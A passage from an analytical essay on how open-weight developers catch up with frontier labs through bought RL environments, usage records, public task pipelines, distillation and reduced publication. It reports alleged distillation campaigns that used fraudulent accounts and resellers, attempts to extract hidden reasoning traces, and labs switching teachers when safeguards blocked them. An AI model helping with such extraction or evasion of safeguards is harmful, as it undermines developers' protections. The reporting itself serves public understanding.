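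Suppliers' sales confirm the demand. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. The Information reported these figures from a financial document it had seen, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarised the report in Chinese. The figures cover all of Mercor's services, not just environments. Sales at Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, are more direct evidence of demand for environments. Its chief executive told Inc. Russia that four of the five large American developers of closed models pay for its environments, and that its annualised revenue had passed $50 million.

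The main difficulty is making many good tasks at once, and money doesn't remove it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said experts were easy enough to find but hard to manage, and that somebody had to check they weren't just handing in a language model's work. Careless suppliers sell website copies too buggy for models to learn from. The better simulations take a lot of invention. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, drawing on The Atlantic, describes a training environment built around a fictional pillow manufacturer, for which the supplier Turing wrote financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. One legal exercise comes with more than 100 made-up documents.

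### Exclusive and shared purchases

A training environment holds a rival back only if the rival can't buy it too. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling environments, most of which kept their products private and supplied them to the leading labs under exclusive contracts. Anthropic was often a new supplier's first customer.

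Other products are "off-the-shelf" data sets, and Forbes found that American companies were selling the same ones to several buyers, including Chinese developers, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Suppliers resell data because it is profitable, since each further sale costs them almost nothing. Inc. Russia puts the gross margin on ready-made data at 80–90% for one supplier, Micro1, though its founder says the company doesn't sell to Chinese model developers.

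ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine American suppliers with Chinese customers. It cites reports that Chinese labs have bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic so they could be confident the products worked. This keeps the buyer from wasting computation on bad environments, although it still has to run the good ones itself. Exclusive contracts give only partial protection, because a supplier barred from reselling its replica of PowerPoint can still build another for a Chinese client and avoid the mistakes it made the first time.

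Kourabi and Patel believe that access to such environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models of late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they offer no experiment to show it. According to notes by bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert's impression in May 2026 was that Chinese developers often found the data on sale poor and preferred to build their own, with researchers spending much of their time on it. Both accounts may be right about different companies. In either case, Chinese developers had a way to get environments.

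Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) adds that it covers data services in general, with no separate estimate for environments. Chinese labs reportedly account for about 2% of Mercor's revenue and pay another supplier, AfterQuery, at least $50 million a year. Together these come to less than $100 million a year, so most of the rest would have to go to Surge, Turing and smaller firms.

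The advantage of buying an environment exclusively also fades with time. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that environments must become twice as difficult every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. An environment that no longer improves the leader's model may still suit a follower half a year behind, and suppliers have a strong incentive to sell it before it loses its value. Private data can also leak. Huxiu reports that a 2026 breach at Mercor exposed four terabytes of data, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the American advantage in specialised data is vanishing quickly.

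### Records of real use

A company that runs a popular coding agent also has records of what its users asked for, what the agent did and whether they kept the result. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix the lost cent. She keeps two of its edits, undoes a third and adds a test of her own. The record contains a realistic request, the original code, a test that can serve as a grader, and an example of an edit she didn't want. With some cleaning up, the company can turn this record into a new RL task. It can also fine-tune a model on the sessions that went well and use the others to decide which kinds of job to build environments for next. Lambert had this sort of feedback in mind when he predicted that closed models would keep an advantage in robustness.

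There is some evidence that such records are valuable. Kourabi and Patel credit them with letting Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, train competitive models of their own without a leading lab's resources. Cursor's example is also a reason to doubt that only the frontier labs will have such records, since an open-weight developer with a popular coding product could collect them too.

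Labs trying to catch up can buy some agentic data. People in the Chinese data industry told Huxiu that a single record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work for around 10,000 yuan. One founder with an already profitable AI product asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend advised him to sell his data instead. At these prices, 10,000 records of user actions would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

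A record therefore costs about as much as a cheap purpose-built task. This shows that buyers expect records to help, but no one outside the companies that have them knows how much they improve a model. A leading lab gets new records every day as a by-product of its business, within the limits its users have agreed to.

### The open supply

The technique for making coding tasks is public. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a benchmark that started from 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 public projects. A language model works out how to install each project. A change becomes a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing else breaks. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes. A second project, SWE-smith, makes more tasks from each code base by adding bugs to working code and keeping those that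 break a test.

The leading labs probably use much the same methods on private code. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for such code is high enough for buyers to acquire defunct start-ups just to get it. For software, then, open developers lack some of the code and perhaps the patience to check it all.

The company Prime Intellect runs a public registry, the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish environments in a common format. It had more than 500 by late 2025. This count is a poor measure of how much a model could learn from them, because an environment can be almost any size. *RLVE* (2025) offers 400, including multiplication and sorting, while one good copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of different tasks. The start-up Arcfront claims to have built over 1,000, according to CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026), but that number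 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

INTELLECT-3 was Prime Intellect's own attempt to train a strong model entirely on open environments. Senghaas and colleagues began with the open-weight base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on public data, including many reasoning traces from an updated R1, and then applied RL. The tasks included:

- 29,300 science questions
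- 21,200 mathematics problems
- 11,600 logic puzzles
- 8,600 programming problems
- 2,200 web-research questions, which Z.ai had generated from public databases with the help of language models
- software repairs, for which the team had containers of more than 20,000 code repositories

The work, including trial runs, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. If the chips ran continuously, that is about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. During RL, 44 of the 60 servers only generated attempts, and the other 16 updated the model.

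INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's finished model, built on the same base, by 88.0% to 82.0% on AIME 2025 and by 69.3% to 61.5% on a programming benchmark. On graduate-level science it was only a point ahead. These gains come from the fine-tuning and the RL together. They are good evidence that outsiders can use public material to match a capable developer's later training in mathematics and programming. Much less can be concluded about long tasks with tools, because the published results include no agentic benchmark and such tasks made up a small share of the listed problems outside software.

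*LegoEnv* (2026) is a more direct and less encouraging test. The project generated synthetic environments and used RL to train the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B on 1,516 of them. Within 40 steps, the model's pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% and stayed in that range, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The training reward kept rising, so the model was improving at its training tasks but not measurably at others.

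Supervised training on the project's environments made two weaker models five to eight points worse at recognising when they should not use a tool. Every practice task had required at least one change, so nothing had rewarded the models for declining.

One small experiment can't show that synthetic environments are useless. DeepSeek used 16 times as many coding tasks for V3.2, and Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot can run more than 10,000 environments at once. But *LegoEnv* suggests that a developer without the leaders' environments may not be able to make up for them by generating its own.

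### Whether agentic skills take longer to copy

If private environments were the main obstacle, open models should take longer to match closed ones on agentic work than on mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues found a shorter lag on agentic tests, at 4.8 to 6 months, than on the reasoning era's tests, at 8.5 months. They ran most of the tests themselves on Prime Intellect's public evaluation software, so differences in set-up are unlikely to explain the result. But the two periods are about a year apart, and followers may have become faster at everything while agentic work remained harder to copy. The reasoning tests also covered more than mathematics.

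Testing mathematics and software skills in the same model avoids that problem. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview on tournament mathematics but scored below Opus 4.6, a model four months older than GLM-5.2, on PortBench, a private software benchmark. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by more than four months in software and showed no lag in mathematics, although harder problems might have revealed one.

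GLM-5.2 was also further behind on long tasks than on short ones in AISI's cyber tests, though these don't include mathematics. Public results show the opposite order, with a lag of two months on Terminal-Bench and four months on the Olympiad gold medal. The private results deserve more weight here because developers can train for a public test.

Open models probably trail by a few months more on long, unfamiliar agentic tasks than on short problems with checkable answers. This extra delay would be much longer if followers had no way to buy, build or imitate the leading labs' environments. Part of it also comes from computation, since long attempts use more of it and followers have less.

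Coding results may be faster to reproduce than results in office work, because so much of the raw material for coding is public. In August 2026, Halluminate gave seven frontier models 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals, and the best model averaged 51%. The leading labs still have a lot to gain from training on tasks like these, but the documents behind a company sale aren't publicly available the way code is.

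## Hidden reasoning and distillation from closed models

A developer that can't buy or build enough practice material can get some of it from a closed model, which will write tasks, work through them and grade other models' attempts for the price of the tokens. All of this is now loosely called distillation. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of doing it on an enormous scale, and they have started to restrict access to their models' reasoning, the part of the output that helps a rival most. Open-weight models should soon fall further behind if distillation accounts for most of the followers' speed and the restrictions work, but both conditions are disputed.

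### What a student can learn from a teacher

In the original technique, from 2015, a weaker model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to the next token. At each position in a text, training minimises

−Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v. Suppose the teacher assigns 70% to "triangle", 25% to "polygon" and very little to everything else. The student learns that "polygon" was also a reasonable choice, which it couldn't learn from one sample of the teacher's writing.

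Rivals can't do this to a closed model, because its programming interface doesn't return the information they would need, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. They can still collect the teacher's text and fine-tune the student on it, minimising

−Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt and y_t is token number t of the teacher's response. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, with the teacher's responses in place of web pages, so every developer already has the software. The response can be a bare answer, an answer with an explanation, or the whole reasoning trace.

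A teacher model can also help without the student imitating its outputs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model for RL by having it grade answers against written criteria. This is most useful for tasks that no program can check, which DeepSeek had largely left out of R1's RL. Anthropic added that some distillers want Claude to write tens of thousands of RL tasks. Suppliers charge $200 to $2,000 per task, so buying 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million. Tasks written by a language model still need testing, though, and many will be useless.

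Most distillation is more routine than this. Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects article, says developers mainly use other companies' models to clean up and rewrite data they already have. Closed developers also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore separates authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

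### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number of at most three digits, while R1's traces averaged about 6,000 tokens. A student model trained on the traces can imitate every step, including the places where the teacher noticed a mistake and went back, instead of having to work out how to reach the answer from the number alone. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 600,000 reasoning examples, which would total some 3.6 billion tokens at that length, compared with a few million at most for the same number of bare answers.

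DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat a Qwen model of the same size trained with RL by more than 25 points on AIME 2024. But this compares training on reasoning traces with RL, so it doesn't show how well a student model would have done with R1's final answers alone. Closed models usually give users something between a full trace and a bare answer, often a tidy explanation without the dead ends.

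Closed developers evidently think the difference is large. In an October 2026 post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for a distiller. OpenAI never showed o1's full traces by default. Google showed Gemini's for a time, and some early research on reasoning used them, but it later hid them too. Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. All three companies now give users a summary of the reasoning, which lets people follow roughly what the model did without seeing the original traces. Researchers have nevertheless recovered hidden traces from closed models, or produced substitutes that were about as useful for training.

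Hiding the reasoning traces did not stop the first reproduction, because R1-Zero learned to reason without examples. OpenAI still suspected DeepSeek of using output from OpenAI's models and opened an inquiry with Microsoft soon after R1 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. DeepSeek denies it. The small replications of R1-Zero suggest that at least the reasoning method could spread without stolen traces.

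### Distillation and RL together

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment suggests that distillation beats RL, but Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Oxford, found the opposite. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a range of small models on the same mathematics questions, using either distillation or RL, and averaged the results over three standard tests. RL scored higher in almost every case, and distillation followed by RL did better than either method alone.

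The two findings probably differ because DeepSeek's teacher was further ahead of its students. They copied a model with 671 billion parameters, which was far more capable than they could have become through practice alone. Nearly all the Oxford students copied a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and some of those students were about as large. Copying should help most when the teacher is much more capable than the student, as it is when a follower distils from a frontier model.

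The Oxford experiments also help explain why combining distillation with RL works. RL did more to raise the chance that a model's first attempt was right, while distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, because imitating a teacher leads the student to try approaches it would rarely have tried. The student makes more mistakes as a result, but it now has some chance of solving problems it used to fail, and RL can build on that. If distillation raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 10%, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success for RL to learn from rises from 28% to 81%.

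The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the result as a flywheel (CNAS, 2026). A model trained on collected outputs can solve more of the problems in its RL training, so it learns from harder ones. Developers can then use what it learns to train the next model.

Javaheri and colleagues lacked the compute to try the combination on models above 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 900 times as many. DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and RL when it trained the full-size R1, so the sequence works in large models, but the traces came from DeepSeek's own earlier models. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much a closed teacher adds at that size on long tasks with tools.

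### The campaigns that closed developers allege

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says Chinese developers get around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In February it accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and under 1% to DeepSeek.

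In June Anthropic told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated another 28.8 million Claude responses, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported. Three months later Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the totals again. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives that report's figures by company and lists seven accused laboratories, adding Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the earlier four.

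| Accuser | Accused | Volume | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July |
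| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges | June to July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, and others | 16,000 requests on the two busiest days | 1 to 28 July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Not every exchange is a training example, either. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. A company that does this may only want to give its customers better answers. But if it keeps the exchanges, it also acquires records of real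 use, which open-weight developers otherwise find hard to get, together with a frontier model's replies.

Alibaba's campaign was more clearly about training. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune three generations of Qwen models and had Claude help build its training systems and RL environments. Such help could speed up a follower without any copying, and it would not show up in a count of distilled tokens.

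OpenAI made its accusation on 30 September. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI traced attempts to extract hidden reasoning to a network of more than 15,000 users and linked a significant part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests, far fewer than Anthropic's millions, but it included only those that matched one pattern of extraction. A quarter of them, if successful, would have yielded about as many readable traces as the few thousand DeepSeek needed to begin R1's training. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* noted that OpenAI gave neither a success rate nor the number of users linked to Moonshot.

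A more specific claim came in late October, when The Indian Express carried a Reuters summary of an article in The Information. The article's unnamed sources said DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash released on 17 October. OpenAI had announced the start of Astra's rollout on 3 September, so DeepSeek would have had about six weeks at most to collect the outputs and train on them. That is ample time to fine-tune a model but too little to train a new base model. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek used Astra's outputs in the last stages of training, on a base model it already had.

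### What outsiders can check

The White House accused Moonshot of using distillation on a large scale to make Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied in July. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three American security agencies issued a warning about distillation in September that covered six Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied, according to the same article, that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek immediately answered Reuters' questions about Astra.

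The accusers have published their conclusions but not the records behind them. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data for the Astra claims.

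Even complete logs could show only that a company had collected Claude's responses, not that it had trained a model on them, and still less that the training had improved the model. Anthropic comes closest to showing this in the case of MiniMax. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. If Anthropic's account is right, this is good evidence of what MiniMax intended.

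Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations looked for traces of distillation by giving open-weight models 90 questions. They found that, for some prompts, Kimi K3's reasoning was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one, Inkling, showed no such similarity to Claude. The Indian Express quotes the researchers' caution that the work "cannot causally establish distillation". Models can pick up one another's habits indirectly, for instance from web pages that a language model wrote. Still, the Kimi K3 result somewhat weakens Moonshot's denial, and the DeepSeek result shows that not every Chinese model shows the same similarity.

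### How much the volumes can explain

In response to the February accusations, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Ai2's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data that could have come from such a source, and he thought ten times as much would be quite reasonable. So by his estimate, the two companies had enough data to improve their models meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

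He still doubted that distillation was crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining. Training on a strong teacher's responses sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so using them to improve a model is a research problem in itself. Claude's output also can't replace the student's own attempts in RL, which take most of the computing. Interconnects adds that Chinese developers' published research shows that they have excellent RL systems despite their shortage of chips.

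The September figures weaken the part of his argument that depends on volume. Twelve million exchanges in two weeks is 80 times the DeepSeek total that he dismissed. At his assumed lengths, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly 75 to 190 times Olmo's fine-tuning data. The true lengths are unknown, and customers' requests may be much shorter than the agentic sessions he seems to have had in mind. But if Anthropic's September count is right, the quantities are no longer too small to matter for any of the four companies it covers.

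Alibaba's exchanges would have cost $23 million to $57 million at $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize assumed for RL attempts. According to Lambert, a company would pay this much because distillation substitutes for chips. A developer with money but too few processors can rent the teacher model's computing power one request at a time, which is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

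His point that the student model must do its own RL still holds, but it proves less than it seems to, because the Oxford results suggest that distilling first makes the RL more productive. A follower lab with a tenth of the leader's chips might need that saving most.

Anthropic attributed over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot made the best open-weight model of the autumn. Four companies are too few for a proper correlation, and Anthropic counted their exchanges over different periods. Still, the ranking suggests that once a developer has a few million exchanges, its base model, its RL and its skill at choosing data matter more than getting millions more. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, drew a similar conclusion from Kimi K3, telling The Information that it challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning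 from American ones.

Lambert also argues that a student model can overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus model, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus. A student trained on a teacher's best outputs and then improved by RL is not limited to the teacher's level. By the time it overtakes the teacher, though, the teacher's developer will usually have a newer model.

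Epoch AI's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving in compute makes it possible to put the dispute in months. In the earlier formula for the lag, with the leader's compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a threefold saving shortens the lag by

ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years

or about five months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead, the saving is worth a little over three. An open-weight developer that is four months behind would then be seven to nine months behind without distillation. Tom's Hardware's nine-month scenario is at the top of this range. If Lambert is right and the true saving is closer to 1.3-fold, the loss would be only about a month.

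### Guarding the traces

Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%. The company now limits how reasoning data moves between accounts, screens requests with a two-stage filter, and bans or charges persistent offenders. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also reports Anthropic's claim that the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

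This would be a very large reduction, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reported that the figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company admits it doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold against new techniques. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a distiller who passed for an ordinary customer would be missing from the total and make the safeguards look more effective.

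The data left after a cut of 90% to 99% could still be useful. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fall to between 1.5 and 15 million, compared with 16 million for the three companies accused in February combined. The claim also covers only reasoning tokens, so distillers can still collect final answers, watch how Claude uses its tools, and have it write tasks or grade attempts, though the bans and charges make all of this more expensive.

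Stricter protection is possible, but it also affects legitimate customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake, and some developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new limits. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. It could also offer its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will risk giving up its API. He expects restrictions on distillation to be much harder to enforce than restrictions on chips. Uren (2026) expressed similar doubts in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

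A defence that covers one subject may work better. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, but found its safeguards too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The safeguards didn't stop the distillation, but they pushed Zhipu to a weaker teacher. Losing access to the newest model would add directly to the lag of a follower that depends on its teacher.

Distillers can also change suppliers. Sources in the reporting on Astra said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. But the campaign OpenAI linked to Moonshot ran in July, when Anthropic was still attributing millions of exchanges to the same company. If the accusations are true, Moonshot was trying both suppliers at once and may only have relied more on OpenAI later. OpenAI has also tightened its protections. Even so, as long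 as one frontier developer's reasoning is easier to reach than the others', a follower can switch to that developer's model and lose only the difference between the two models as teachers.

### Separating distillation from everything else

The tightened defences make it possible to test whether distillation saves followers a lot of compute. If it does, open-weight models whose developers gathered their data after the autumn of 2026 should trail by several months more than their predecessors did. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release, compared with 95 for K3, but Moonshot could have collected some of its data before Anthropic's safeguards took full effect, and may have used Astra afterwards. A model takes about three months to train, so releases in early 2027 will be the first real test.

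Even then, a simple before-and-after comparison will detect only a large effect. The flagships in Raschka's series have trailed by 64 to 175 days, so a one-month change would be indistinguishable from the usual variation. Lags could also lengthen because of the chip rules or an unusually big advance by a leader.

Comparing the lag across skills would help separate the loss of distillation from other causes. Anthropic says the February campaigns concentrated on agentic work, tool use and coding. Contest mathematics needs a teacher model much less, because answers can be checked automatically. If the lag grew by four months in agentic work and by one month in mathematics, other causes would probably account for about one of those four months, and the loss of distillation for much of the remaining three. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chip shortage also hurts agentic training more,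 since each attempt takes longer. Comparing developers that relied heavily on closed models with those that didn't would be a useful second check, if anyone could establish which developers had done so.

An experiment would give a much clearer answer. A developer of closed models could train three copies of an open-weight base model with the same RL and the same amount of compute, giving one copy no outputs from its best model, another only the answers, and the third the full reasoning traces. The developer owns the teacher model, so this wouldn't violate anyone's terms. Ai2 spent about nine days on everything after pretraining for its first 32-billion-parameter Think model. If its whole cluster of 1,024 chips was busy throughout, that would cost about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Three such runs would cost around $1.3 million, which is small given that these companies call distillation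 a threat to national security.

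## Less publication and models kept from release

The companies that could run that experiment now publish much less about how they train their models and have kept some of their strongest models from the public. Secrecy about how o1 was trained hardly delayed R1, but withholding a model entirely could delay other developers more, because they can't compare their own models with it or train on its outputs.

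### From the GPT-3 paper to a 2026 system card

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 contained most of what a competent team with enough chips needed to train a similar model. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, the company declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or method, citing competition and safety. It hasn't gone back to publishing as much detail as it did for GPT-3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in three short paragraphs, and most of the rest concerns how the model behaves, such as how well it resists attempts to get round its safety training.

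| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 | o1 launch, 2024 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | 175 billion parameters in 96 layers | A Transformer of undisclosed size | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training data | Five sources and their shares | Public and licensed data | Public and proprietary data | Broad categories; over 10 trillion text tokens |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | No total | A chart without amounts | Over 100,000 chips, for an unstated time |
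| Method | Detailed settings | Pretraining, then RL from human feedback | RL on chains of thought | RL on chains of thought |

The o1 material still gave rivals two valuable facts. Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning worked, and scores kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for training and for thinking time. Two years later, the Astra card adds almost nothing to that description of the method.

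Most of what outsiders know about Astra's data comes from a summary that European law requires. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI puts the amount of text in the largest category, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would also include the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, private data from third parties, and examples of office work by experienced professionals. A rival can learn from the summary what kinds of data to collect but would still have to collect the data itself.

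The chip count comes from an OpenAI statement reported in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. It is about 200 times the number of chips DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Nobody can calculate the total compute from it without knowing how long the run lasted.

Other companies have become less open too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Their average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37, while Anthropic lost five and Google six. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics.

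The fall is partly because the team changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some developers also stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index is also a poor guide to how easily outsiders can reproduce a model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all released open weights, averaged 30, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged about 40. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) based DeepSeek's score on R1. A company can publish the year's most widely copied training recipe and still score badly, because about two-thirds of the indicators concern other things, such as usage policies and effects on society.

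Google DeepMind used to publish more freely than most. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that "strategic" papers about generative AI face a six-month embargo and that researchers must persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and every model discussed here builds on it.

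### Whether secrecy slows followers

Among GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1-preview, the best-documented model took the longest to reproduce, which suggests that a lack of papers was not the main obstacle for followers. After the detailed GPT-3 paper, about two years passed before an international research project released BLOOM, an open-weight model of the same size. Llama 3.1 405B came 16 months after the uninformative GPT-4 report. DeepSeek followed o1-preview in about four months, although OpenAI had published no recipe.

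Secrecy may still have delayed reproduction by some months. Few groups outside the large companies had the chips to train a GPT-3 in 2020, whereas R1 was an unusually easy case, and that difference is large enough to hide such a delay.

In the compute model used earlier, with efficiency improving threefold a year, learning each method six months late (about the length of DeepMind's embargo) costs a follower a one-off two and a half months. If the follower never learned any of the leader's new methods, and found none itself, its lag would grow by

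ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years

every year, or about five months. A late leak therefore costs a follower much less than a secret that holds. So far most secrets have got out eventually, and published papers are only one of the routes.

The simplest route is the news that something works. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes an extreme case from mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent almost a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, before a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had resolved two of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and had a proof for Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started.

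OpenAI may have had help beyond the rumour. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI also gave some of the credit to a jump in its model's ability. A company can attempt several proofs at once with a few days of computing, whereas a rumour about a training method only helps a follower choose which expensive experiments to try first.

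People also carry methods with them when they change jobs, and they can tell a new employer which ideas failed, something papers rarely mention. DeepMind has tried to prevent this with contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Followers are typically three to six months behind, so much of what such a person knew would be out of date by the time they could use it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce such clauses, so staff can probably still take methods from one American company to another.

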